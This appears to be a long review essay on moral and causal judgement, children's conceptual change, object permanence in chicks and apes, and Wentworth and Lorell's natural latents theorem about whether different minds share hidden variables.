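Abnormal events that break no rule are harder for Alicke to explain, since nobody blames a coin for landing heads or a machine part for failing. But a rare action may be evidence about the person's mind. Kirfel and Lagnado point out in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* that researchers often neglect what the people in these stories know. Someone who rarely acts can predict what a colleague who acts regularly will do, so he is better placed to foresee the result. In experiments published in 2021, Kirfel and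 Lagnado found that people no longer treated the unusual action as more of a cause when both agents had equal knowledge.

The rule-breaking stories in which either person's action was enough are the best evidence against Alicke. If blame inflated causal judgements, Billy should have seemed more of a cause when he wasn't supposed to be there, but he seemed less of one. The same experiment also gives Alicke some support, because breaking a rule raised the wrongdoer's causal rating less in the story with a good outcome, a car that started, than in the other stories. Alicke and his colleagues had found the same pattern. People may be reluctant to give a bad person credit. Blame therefore seems to affect some causal judgements, but it can't fully explain the effect of normality.

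### Bad luck and bad intentions

Causal judgements also affect blame. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman asked people to judge characters in short stories. In one, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. The versions differed in whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought that welding would burn it, and whether it did. People's judgements of how wrong she was to go ahead depended mostly on her desires and beliefs. Their judgements of how much blame or punishment she deserved also depended on whether she had caused a burn.

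Cushman also compared failed attempts. A runner tries to kill a rival by putting something in his food, wrongly believing that the rival is allergic to it. In one version the rival is unharmed. In the other he happens to die from a different ingredient that someone else had put in. The runner's action and intention were the same in both versions, but people thought he deserved less punishment when the rival died, because something else had caused the death.

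Cushman proposes that people judge in two ways. They start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and they start from an action and ask what the person had in mind. When the rival dies, people judging in the first way trace the death to the other ingredient, so they judge the runner leniently. When nobody dies, there is no harm to trace, so the runner's intention counts for more.

People also tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act, which psychologists call omission bias. In a 1991 study by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing and wants him to eat the dressing. He either recommends it or says nothing when his opponent chooses it. Many participants thought recommending it was worse, although the player's intention and the result were the same. A 2020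 replication by Jamison, Yay and Feldman found the same difference.

This is roughly what Gerstenberg's model would predict. Both the push and the brother's silence pass the "whether" test, but only the push transfers force to the man. But omission bias may not extend to every choice. Ilana Ritov and Baron reported in 1990 that many people would refuse a vaccine unless it killed far fewer children than the disease did. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later did not find a general bias of this kind in vaccination decisions.

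### Ten societies

Most of this evidence comes from Americans. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) studied 322 people in Los Angeles, a Ukrainian village and eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners. Participants judged stories about theft, physical harm, poisoning and breaking a food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose, and in others the act was an accident, such as taking someone else's bag by mistake.

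People in every society studied took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but the degree varied widely. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, and least on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Its importance within each society also depended on the offence.

People on Yasawa, like people in some other Pacific societies, discourage speculation about others' thoughts. To test whether this affects their moral judgements, Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) asked Yasawans to compare accidents with failed attempts to do harm. Yasawans judged the accidents more harshly, while North Americans did not. But when the researchers first prompted them to think about people's thoughts, Yasawans judged the failed attempts more harshly. Evidently they can use intentions to judge others, and their customs affect how readily they do so. A Yasawan family might therefore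 care less than a Californian one about whether the brother meant to push the man, and more about whether he pushed him.

### One death to prevent five

In *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues compared dilemmas in which saving five workers from a runaway trolley would kill one man. In the Switch version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill the man. In the Loop version, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley will stop only because it hits him. In the Footbridge version, the bystander has to push the man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

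Overall, 81% of participants approved of sacrificing the man in the Switch version, 72% in the Loop version and 51% in the Footbridge version. The order was the same in every country. The five live and the one dies in all three versions, so people who cared only about who survives would approve of all three equally. The man's death is a side effect in the Switch version and the means of saving the others in the Loop and Footbridge versions. In the Footbridge version, the bystander also uses his own strength to kill him. This dissociation test varies the causal history while keeping the outcome fixed, and it gives the best evidence that people in many countries value causal history for itself.

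The level of approval varied more between countries than the order did. People were less willing to sacrifice the man in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. The researchers suggest that an unpopular choice is riskier there, because approving of the sacrifice may make someone seem a less trustworthy friend. This is a correlation between countries, and the participants were visitors to a website, who were probably younger and better educated than other people in their countries. They also judged hypothetical cases, and might act differently on a real bridge.

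## Hidden variables that later learning replaces

To judge who caused a death, a person needs some idea of what death is, and a young child's idea differs from an adult's. At about three years and eight months, Susan Carey's daughter Eliza thought it was funny that you can still see statues even though they aren't alive, since her grandfather was dead and she couldn't see him. Carey explained that chairs are never alive, so they can't die. Eliza agreed, and said it was funny that you could still see tables and chairs too.

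In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, Carey (1988) argues that preschoolers have one concept, "not alive", where adults have two, "dead" and "inanimate". The child's concept also covers things that are absent or unreal. When Carey asked preschoolers for examples of things that are not alive, they named George Washington, monsters and pictures, but not tables or chairs. If learning can reorganise a hidden variable this much, it may also change what a person's values refer to.

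### New beliefs and new concepts

Most learning adds beliefs without changing concepts. Shtulman (2014) contrasts the discovery of Neptune with the discovery that the Earth orbits the Sun. Astronomers already had the concept of a planet, and Neptune was one more example. But people who thought of planets as lights wandering across the sky could not call the Earth a planet without changing what they meant by the word.

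Carey calls such a shift conceptual change, and bases her account on the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. Kuhn calls two theories locally incommensurable when some claims of one cannot be translated into the language of the other. For example, eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. Their term "dephlogisticated air" referred sometimes to oxygen and sometimes to air with extra oxygen. A translator could choose the right modern phrase each time, but readers would not see why the chemists had used a single term. To understand the chemists, readers have to learn the old concept, much as they would learn a foreign language.

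Chemists eventually dropped phlogiston. Carey says she knows of no childhood concept that was dropped in this way, presumably because children learn their words from adults. She does find concepts that split, such as "not alive", and concepts that merge. For example, preschoolers think of animals as things that act and of plants as more like rocks, but by about ten they put both into a single category of living things. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, argues that some concepts last, such as that of a physical object, which even young infants have and adults still use to tell one thing from another.

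It is hard to tell a new concept from a new belief. One four-year-old told his mother that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats, but that worms have "short worms". He thought babies were small creatures that needed bigger ones to look after them, so a small worm, which can do everything a big one can, wasn't a baby. He might have had an adult's concept of a baby and a mistaken belief about worms. Carey doubts this, because preschoolers also don't realise that all animals eat and breathe, so their whole idea of an animal seems different from an adult's.

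Carey also has to explain how anyone could acquire a concept that they cannot define in terms of the concepts they already have. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she proposes that learners start with placeholders, which are words they can relate to one another before they know what the words mean. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" but cannot fetch four toys. Over the next year or more, they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". They then notice that moving to the next word in the list is like adding one more object, which gives them the meaning of the other number words they know. Carey took the idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared a child learning language to someone climbing a chimney by pressing against both sides.

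Lance Rips and colleagues object that this analogy would also fit a list that starts again after its last word, as the days of the week do. The child needs some further reason to think that numbers do not repeat.

### Weight and density

Two identical steel blocks together weigh twice as much as one, but they are no denser. No single quantity can behave in both ways, so adults need separate concepts of weight and density. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) investigated in *On differentiation* whether children have one concept that combines the two.

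The researchers tested 78 children aged three to nine. Even the three-year-olds distinguished weight from size. They could usually say which blocks would fit into a box, and which would make a foam bridge collapse onto a toy alligator. To test the children's understanding of density, the researchers showed them that steel pieces are heavier than aluminium pieces of the same size. The children then sorted ten pieces, covered in yellow paper, into a steel family and an aluminium family. Two small steel pieces were lighter than two large aluminium ones. The smallest steel piece weighed 72 grams and the largest aluminium piece 300 grams, so a child who went by weight alone would put both in the wrong family.

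| Age | Sorted by density | Mixed density and weight | Sorted by weight | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 6% | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 5 | 22% | 50% | 28% | 0% |
| 6–7 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 8–9 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

Smith and colleagues concluded that most three- and four-year-olds have no concept of density. Children of five to seven have one concept that covers both how heavy a thing is and how heavy it is for its size, and many eight- and nine-year-olds have separated the two.

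Children who mixed weight and density might judge one piece by its density and the next by its weight, depending partly on what they had just handled. When they sorted one of the four misleading pieces correctly, they had last held a piece of similar size made of the other metal an average of 1.8 pieces earlier, compared with 3.1 pieces earlier when they sorted it wrongly.

The exact ages are uncertain, because each age group had only 12 to 18 children and the results depended on the task. When children were asked which of two pieces was steel, they made almost twice as many errors on the misleading pieces as when they sorted them. Smith and colleagues think the comparison required harder reasoning. Kloos and colleagues (2010), in *Situated Naïve Physics*, go further and argue that the constraints of a task determine what children seem to know about density.

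Teaching can help children separate the concepts. In a project run by TERC, an education research organisation, eight- to eleven-year-olds learned to stack small cylinders to match the size of a larger one before comparing their weights. According to TERC's *Inferring material composition from weight and size*, children in the project did this more often than a control group, and increasingly so as they got older.

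Smith later used a visual analogy with older pupils, in which each object is a set of boxes with dots in them. The number of boxes stands for the object's size, the total number of dots for its weight, and the number of dots per box for its density. An object with six boxes of two dots weighs 12, and one with three boxes of three dots weighs 9, so the smaller object is lighter but denser.

The mixed concept of weight and density is a problem for Kosoy's proposal to map detailed states of the world onto a person's own coarse model. Suppose a five-year-old wants the toy made of "the heavier kind of stuff". If which toy counts as heavier depends on what she held a moment ago, the toys' properties do not determine whether she gets her wish. A helper would have to choose between weight and density for her, and she could not say which she meant.

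### From moving to living

In 1929, Jean Piaget reported that children under six or seven often say that the sun, the wind and bicycles are alive. Carey thinks these children are deciding whether the sun is active, real and present, as opposed to dead, imaginary or just a picture, which is not what adults mean by the question. In 1940, Russell and Dennis asked children whether things such as cars were "alive or dead" and got the same pattern of answers as researchers who asked "alive or not alive". An adult would find it odd to ask whether a car is "alive or dead", because a car cannot be dead.

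According to Carey, preschoolers explain animals' behavior by the animals' wants and beliefs, and know little about the inside of the body beyond blood and bones. They think of eating as something a person does, like playing or having a bath. By about ten, children know that the lungs take in air, the stomach takes in food, and the blood carries both around the body. They can then understand death as the breakdown of these processes. They now judge whether something is alive by its hidden bodily functions rather than its visible activity, so they can count a tree as alive but not the sun.

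Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano argued that children start to think biologically earlier than this. In a 1993 study, they asked children in Japan why we eat every day. Six-year-olds most often chose the answer that the stomach takes in vital power from food, over answers about enjoying food or how the body breaks it down. A six-year-old may therefore already think that life depends on something inside the body, without knowing what it is. Vital power would then be a placeholder that children later replace with ideas about oxygen, nutrients and cells.

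### Old concepts beneath new ones

Learning a scientific theory may not remove a person's earlier naive theory. In the main study of *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), as Scientific American describes it, 150 college students judged 200 scientific statements, some of which conflicted with intuition. Students were slower and less accurate on statements such as "the earth orbits the sun" than on statements such as "the moon orbits the earth", which does not conflict with what children believe.

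Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to remove this conflict by teaching. They gave 138 students seven minutes of instruction on either life or matter, explaining, for example, that algae are alive and comets are not. Students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the topic they had studied rose from 81% to 92%, but they were still about a tenth of a second slower on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones. That delay shrank slightly, but it shrank equally for the topic they had studied and the one they hadn't, so the improvement probably came from practice.

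The kinds of mistakes people make are better evidence that an old theory has survived than delays in their answers. A delay alone does not prove it, since people also take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, though they never held a theory on which penguins were not birds. Shtulman and Young cite research in which students answering quickly said that plants were not alive but rivers and airplanes were. People with Alzheimer's disease make childlike mistakes about what is alive even when they have plenty of time. Professional biologists are slower to confirm that plants are alive than that animals are. In a 2016 study of 104 younger and 48 older adults, Shtulman and Harrington found that intuitive theories persisted more than four decades after people had learned the science.

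The psychologist Deborah Kelemen found something similar in explanations of nature. Children tend to think that natural things exist for a purpose, and Kelemen and Rosset reported in 2009 that adults do too when they must answer quickly. In 2013, Kelemen and colleagues found that even professional physical scientists accepted more of these explanations under time pressure, such as that the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. A hurried reader might accept this because the ozone layer does protect us, without believing that it exists for that purpose. Shtulman and Young also point out that a physicist who studies string theory may think about ozone no more often than anyone else.

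These tendencies might come from belief in a creator, which is widespread in the United States. Joshua Rottman, Kelemen and colleagues therefore tested adults in China, where far fewer people hold this belief. They reported in 2017 that these adults also accepted more purpose-based explanations under time pressure. This makes religious upbringing a less likely explanation, though two countries are too few to show that the tendency is universal.

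### Death in a Vezo village

Old and new concepts can also coexist when neither is a childhood mistake. Astuti and Harris (2008), in *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, studied ideas of death among the Vezo, who live by fishing and honour their dead relatives. They told one of two stories to each of 56 children and teenagers, aged 8 to 17, and 46 adults. Half heard about Rampy, who fell ill and died, and the rest heard about Rapeto, whose family built him a tomb. Everyone then answered 14 questions about whether the dead man's body and mind still worked, such as whether his heart beat and whether he missed his children.

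On average, people who heard about the corpse said that 12.1 of the 14 functions had stopped, while those who heard about the tomb said that 9.9 had. Of those who heard about the corpse, 46% of the children and 35% of the adults said that all 14 had stopped, compared with 4% of the children and 17% of the adults who heard about the tomb. In both versions, people were more likely to say that the body had stopped working than that the mind had.

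In a second study, five-year-olds answered at chance, while seven-year-olds said that almost everything stops when a person or a bird dies. Adults were more likely than the children in the first study to say that the mind continues. The Vezo therefore seem to learn early on that death ends life, and to add a fuller idea of the ancestors later. Parents do not teach children this idea directly. Adults think that children are too young to understand the ancestors, and that knowing about them could put children in danger.

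Each participant heard only one story, so the experiment does not show the same person giving both answers. Astuti's fieldwork is better evidence that the same people can think in both ways. When Vezo people prepare a corpse, they wash it in cold water and pull hard at its tangled hair, because the dead person can't feel anything. But before they close the coffin, they tell the dead person's children to look at their parent's face and never call the parent's name again, in case the parent returns. Later, if a dead relative complains in a dream that her tomb is dirty, they may make an offering to appease her.

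Astuti and Harris doubt that the Vezo feel any contradiction, because the ideas come to mind in different circumstances. In *Ancestors and the afterlife*, Astuti adds that belief in a surviving spirit varies between people as well as between settings, but that this variation does not make the ancestors' power any less compelling.

### What happens to the value

A person who comes to doubt a hidden variable might keep the value that depends on it. A Vezo man may say, beside a corpse, that the dead cannot hear, and still tell his ancestors about a journey before he sets out. This does not show what he would do if he stopped believing in ancestors altogether. His belief returns when he needs it, so he never has to choose between the value and what he thinks is true.

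The value might instead move to a new variable. For most of history, a person's heart and brain stopped working at nearly the same time, so nobody had to decide which mattered. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, doctors had to choose. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting patients in this condition as dead, and many countries later changed their laws to allow it. Doctors could then stop treatment, or remove organs with consent, while the heart was still beating. But families' concern may not have moved with the law, and some still regard a relative with a beating heart as alive.

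People may also give up part of a value. At about three and a half, Eliza wondered how dead people went to the bathroom, and suggested they might have bathrooms under the ground. This worry makes no sense to someone who understands that a dead body no longer digests food. Astuti and Harris planned to ask Vezo adults a similar question, but dropped it because people found it too absurd to answer. Yet the Vezo build tombs as comfortable houses for the dead.

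The clearest documented case of a concern that depends on a concept is the washing of the corpse. People who would not pull a living woman's hair will pull a dead woman's, because they think she no longer feels pain. Most of the other evidence is about what people believe, not what they want. None of these experiments measured what the same people cared about before and after a conceptual change. Researchers could ask preschoolers whether it is wrong to pull up a healthy plant for no reason, then ask them again once they have learned that plants are alive. Comparing them with children of the same age who had not yet learned this would show whether any change in their answers came from the new concept or just from growing older.

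## Whether other species represent the same variables

Comparing people with other animals may help to explain why learning replaces some of the hidden variables that children start with but not others. Birds and mammals separated over 300 million years ago (De Roni, Geraci and colleagues, 2023, *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions*). If a chick and a child both act as if a ball behind a screen still exists, the world may be structured so that almost any mind that has to predict it ends up with a variable for objects it can't see. Wentworth calls the general form of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, very different minds should be able to make sense of at least some of what people value.

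Chicks and children may both represent persisting objects because they inherited the variable from a common ancestor. Or they may both need it because they have similar bodies and live at a similar scale, moving on legs among solid things that are neither enormous nor microscopic to them. A creature that drifted in a cloud of gas might have no use for this variable.

### What newly hatched chicks expect

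Chicks can walk on the day they hatch, and researchers can control everything they have ever seen, which nobody can do with a human baby. Chicks imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they encounter, normally their mother, and they try to stay near it, so where a chick searches shows where it expects to find something it wants.

In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised each chick alone with a small object that became its companion. The chicks got used to rejoining the object after it moved behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the screens differed in slant, height or width, so only one could have hidden the object. The chicks consistently chose that one, even when the researchers had never let them touch or peck the object.

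In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) tested whether chicks need to see things disappear and come back before they expect hidden objects to persist. They raised eight chicks for four days with a virtual object that never went out of sight, then hid it for the first time. On some trials the object moved behind one of two screens, and on others a screen slid in front of it and carried it to one side. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven of the eight did so when the screen had moved.

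In a second experiment, the researchers tried to teach chicks that hidden objects do not move continuously. Four chicks lived in a world where the object always came back from behind the screen it had gone behind, and four others in a world where it always came back from behind the opposite screen. Each chick saw thousands of these events. In the test, the object went behind a screen and the screens stayed up. All eight chicks went to the screen the object had gone behind, including the four that had always seen it return from behind the opposite one.

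This is strong evidence that the expectation does not come from experience of hidden things. It is weaker evidence that the chicks represented a continuous hidden path, because they might have gone to where the object vanished. That rule does not fully explain the sliding-screen trials, where the object vanished in the middle of the room. Each group also had only four chicks, though each chick took part in enough trials for its own preference to be statistically significant.

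The review *Thinking chickens* reports that chicks find it harder to predict where a ball they have imprinted on will come to rest from the direction it was moving when it disappeared. Chicks often do better on such tasks when the goal is a social partner, so a failure may reflect a lack of interest.

An object's appearance changes with the viewing angle, so a chick also has to infer that two views show the same object. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that chicks that had seen just three images of their first object, 15 degrees apart, could recognise it from new angles. But this ability depends on experience. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects.

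Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara found that newly hatched chicks with no visual experience also preferred to stay near objects that moved by themselves rather than objects that something else had pushed (*Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*). A chick could have this preference without any idea of an agent, because it can see whether an object started moving without contact. Chicks do not respond to every possible sign of life, though. Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues (2023) found that they had no preference for objects that kept a stable body orientation (*Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*).

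### Kinds without words

Twelve-month-old infants use kinds such as "book" and "telephone" to work out how many objects a box contains, and words may help them. Monkeys and apes have no words, so testing them can show whether language is necessary. Natacha Mendes, Hannes Rakoczy and Josep Call let great apes see one piece of food go into a box. When the apes reached in and found a different kind of food, they searched longer than when they found the piece they had seen, apparently because they inferred that the box held a second piece. Webb Phillips and Laurie Santos had reported a similar result with rhesus monkeys in 2007.

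Phillips, Santos and a colleague then adapted Keil's raccoon story for monkeys. An experimenter made one fruit look like another, for example by putting a coconut's shell over an apple, and pretended to put a piece from its inside into a box. The monkeys searched longer when the piece they found did not match the fruit's original inside, so they had kept track of something its appearance no longer showed. But they had seen the original fruit, and might only have remembered that an apple was under the shell. A child who says the raccoon is still a raccoon goes further, because the child is never told that an unaltered raccoon is hidden under the fur.

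### Do apes expect others to act on false beliefs?

In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films based on the anticipatory-looking test that Southgate's team had used with two-year-olds. A person in an ape costume attacked a man and hid in one of two haystacks, then ran off while the man was away. When the man came back with a stick, most of the apes that anticipated his next move looked first at the haystack where he wrongly believed his attacker was hiding.

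Cecilia Heyes objected that the apes might have responded to the colours and movements in the films rather than to anyone's beliefs. Krupenye and colleagues replaced the actors with moving shapes, and the effect disappeared. The apes might also have learned a rule that people search where they last saw something. Kano and colleagues tested this in 2019 with two kinds of barrier that looked the same from a distance, but up close one was opaque and the other see-through. Each ape explored one kind, then watched a film in which a person went behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque expected the person to look in the old place.

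This test is well designed because both groups saw the same film and differed only in what they knew about the barrier. It shows that apes use their own experience to work out what another individual can see. But an ape could pass by tracking what the person last saw, without any concept of false belief. Daniel Horschler, Evan MacLean and Laurie Santos argued in 2020 that the evidence that other primates represent beliefs remained weak. In an earlier study by Juliane Kaminski and colleagues, chimpanzees competing for food took account of whether a rival knew where it was, but not of whether the rival was mistaken. The positive results also depend on anticipatory looking, which has replicated poorly in toddlers. Apes probably represent what another individual has seen, as people do, but may not represent what that individual wrongly believes.

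### The dispute over innateness

Spelke argues that core knowledge is innate and ancient, because humans and other animals share it and animals have it without the relevant experience. Besides the chicks, she describes Eleanor Gibson's visual cliff, a glass-covered platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side as soon as they could see. Cats raised in the dark walked on both sides at first. They came to avoid the deep side as their sight improved, even though they had always walked on it safely.

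Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, reply that such experiments show only that the missing experience was probably unnecessary, which leaves open whether other experience was needed. Brains develop in response to many things before birth, including activity they generate themselves. Moore and Lewkowicz also warn against reasoning from birds to babies. A bird's wing and a human arm come from the same ancestral limb, but their bones differ in important ways.

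In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), Spelke revises her definition of an innate cognitive system to one that already works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things the system deals with. She says her critics define learning so broadly, as any functional change that results from experience, that concussion would count. She also says that treating every source of stimulation as potentially crucial until someone has ruled it out is an impossible standard, since the heartbeat is one such source and no animal can live without it.

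Much of this disagreement is about words. Both sides accept that the systems develop, and Spelke suspects that the most important experiences before birth are ones that the brain produces. Wood and colleagues suggest that a developing brain might learn to expect objects from such experiences. Before an animal opens its eyes, waves of activity cross its retina as connected patches that move along continuous paths.

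By Spelke's definition, the chicks' expectation about hidden objects is innate. But Wood and colleagues report that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence, so an expectation can be innate in her sense and still need normal visual experience to develop properly. Moore and Lewkowicz are right that "innate" does not explain how the variable develops, though Spelke is right that ordinary learning from hidden objects does not explain it either.

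If chicks and children inherit the variable, their agreement is weaker evidence that the world leads each learner to it. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes brain circuits shared by birds and mammals, which make common descent plausible. Shared mistakes also point to inheritance, because separate learners may each find the right answer but are less likely to make the same odd mistake. When researchers disoriented rats in a rectangular room, the rats used the distance and direction of the walls to look for food, and ignored the colour of the one white wall. According to Spelke, disoriented 18-month-olds similarly ignored a brightly coloured wall. The parallel is imperfect, because Amy Learmonth and colleagues found in 2002 that children do use a coloured wall in a larger room.

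Even if both lineages inherited the variable from a common ancestor, they may have kept it for 300 million years because the structure of the world makes it useful. Better evidence for this would come from animals whose last common ancestor with people probably had no such variable. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson reported in 2017 that *Portia* jumping spiders, which stalk other spiders, are less ready to attack if the number of prey changes while the prey are out of sight. This hints that these spiders also represent unseen prey. But like people, they hunt solid things with eyes and legs, so a similar way of life could still explain the resemblance.

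### When one mind's variable must appear in another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach the question mathematically. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a generative model of the same environment. They agree on how likely every combination of two observations, X₁ and X₂, is, but may disagree about everything else, including which hidden variables explain those observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers.

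She can be sure if her variable, Λ, meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once she knows Λ, neither observation tells her anything more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that she can work out Λ from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their example of redundancy is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can see in any small patch of the frame. Colour alone may not meet the mediation condition, because two patches can also share the same lighting. Their example of a full natural latent is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. You can measure almost the same temperature in any reasonably large portion of the gas. Once you know it, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in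 one portion gives you almost no information about those in a distant one.

Bob's variable also has to meet the mediation condition, but need not meet the redundancy condition. Suppose that Bob's variable has the value b, and that p is the probability, given b, that Alice's variable has the value a. Alice's variable equals a exactly when f₁(X₁) = a, and also exactly when f₂(X₂) = a. Given b, the observations X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the probability that both are true is p × p. But they are always true together, so that probability is also p. Therefore

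p = p²

and p must be 0 or 1. Once Bob's variable is fixed, Alice's is certain. If Alice's variable is the temperature, Bob may keep track of much more than temperature, but his variable has to contain it.

No condition on Alice's variable weaker than redundancy gives the same guarantee. Bob might use the complete state of the first portion of the gas, X₁, as his hidden variable. This trivially satisfies the mediation condition, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can't add any information about it. Alice's variable can then be a function of Bob's only if she can compute it from X₁. Bob might equally have used X₂, so she must be able to compute it from X₂ as well, which is what the redundancy condition requires.

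Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions that allow for errors. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails is more common, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two results usually agree, unless the coin is almost fair. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair toss. Their theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

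### Objects, goals, essences and selves

Wentworth and Lorell do not apply the two conditions to the variables that psychologists study. Doing so extends their work informally, and the conclusions are judgements rather than theorems.

An object's motion is a good candidate for a variable that other species also represent. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side. Seeing it on either side reveals its size, speed and direction, and someone who knows these can learn little more about one sight from the other. This no longer holds if something behind the screen might stop the ball, or if the object is a pile of sand that might scatter. An object's history is a much worse candidate. If a perfect copy of the grandfather's watch is possible, nobody can tell from the watch in the drawer whether he wore it. A mind could model watches perfectly well without a variable for "the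 original", unless it also had to explain the family's letters and photographs.

A goal meets the conditions if there is enough behaviour to infer it from. Suppose the walker at the fork is equally likely to want A or B, which is one bit of uncertainty. With β = 1, observing one turn leaves 0.53 bits on average, and observing five independent turns leaves about 0.07. We can therefore usually infer the same goal from either of two long stretches of her behaviour. But if she has misremembered the map, the same error affects both stretches, and her goal no longer explains everything they have in common. The variable would also have to include her beliefs, which we may not be able to infer from some stretches of behaviour.

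Species membership meets the conditions better than the essence that people think lies behind it. You can identify a tiger from either its stripes or its roar, and once you know it is a tiger, its stripes give you less information about its roar. The two still share some information, for instance about the tiger's age. The conditions don't require an inner nature, so a person who believes in one and a biologist who thinks in terms of breeding populations can use the same variable, "tiger or not", and explain it differently. Race meets the conditions much less well, because knowing a person's race leaves most other facts about them open.

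The true self is the least promising of the four. If Phineas is kind for ten years and cruel for the next ten, we would infer a different true self from each period, so redundancy fails. People can keep the idea by deciding that only the kind years show who he is, but then what they call his true self depends on their own values, as it did for Mark's sister and father. So no single variable in a good model of Mark's behaviour would match what both of them mean.

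### Doubts about the theorem and its use

The guarantee holds only if Bob agrees with Alice about how likely the observations are and his variable accounts for everything that connects those observations. A chick may not meet either condition. It may have a crude rule that works in a farmyard, and no theorem implies that such a rule contains the human idea of an object. Wentworth and Lorell point out that even when the guarantee holds, the two agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

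The paper also has few worked examples. It calculates the errors for the coin, but argues only informally that temperature and the bias of a die meet the conditions. In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had criticized Wentworth's earlier work on natural abstractions more broadly, arguing that the theorems did not establish the hypothesis that different minds converge on the same concepts, and that there were too few experiments. The 2025 theorem addresses part of this criticism by specifying precisely when translation is possible. It does not show how often the world contains variables that meet the conditions, or that a mind able to compute such a variable will use it.

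Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have singled out most of the things that a word might mean. Researchers find human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can merge two networks into one that works. But people trained these networks largely on human writing and photographs, which already reflect human concepts. Engineers also usually merge networks adapted from the same original, so the networks may agree because of their shared origin, as chicks and children may. A fairer test would be to train networks separately on data that people had not selected or described, then check whether their representations of objects, goals and kinds could be translated into one another.

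## Whether the variables in computational models are in the mind

Psychologists usually have only people's answers to work from, whereas engineers can look inside a neural network for a variable. A computational model can match people's answers without sharing the variables behind them. The food-truck model, for example, closely predicts people's ratings of what the student wants, but people may have reached those ratings in a simpler way. This matters to anyone trying to satisfy another person's values, because a wish depends on the variable the person uses, which may not be the one in the best-fitting model.

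Two models with different hidden variables can even agree on every answer. Suppose a light beam rests on a pivot, with a 3-kilogram weight 2 metres to the left and a 2-kilogram weight 4 metres to the right. One model multiplies each weight by its distance to get the turning force on each side. The result is 6 on the left and 8 on the right, so the beam tips right. Another model works out the balance point of the two weights, which is (8 − 6) / 5 = 0.4 metres to the right of the pivot, so the beam tips right again. In general, with weight w₁ at distance d₁ on the left and w₂ at d₂ on the right, the models predict that the beam tips right if:

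turning forces: w₂d₂ > w₁d₁

balance point: (w₂d₂ − w₁d₁) / (w₁ + w₂) > 0

The total weight is always positive, so the two conditions always agree, and asking people which way beams tip cannot reveal which model they use. Asking where to move the pivot might, because someone who has already found the balance point should answer faster than someone who has only compared two forces.

### What a model claims

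David Marr, who studied vision, separated the problem a mind solves from the steps it takes to solve it, and both from the brain tissue that carries out the steps. The two beam models solve the same problem by different steps. Baker and colleagues make a claim only about the problem. They say people infer beliefs and desires together, but they don't say people weigh every combination at once, as their program does. An observer might instead start with no view about what the student believes, infer his desires from his whole path, and then use those desires to work out what he had believed.

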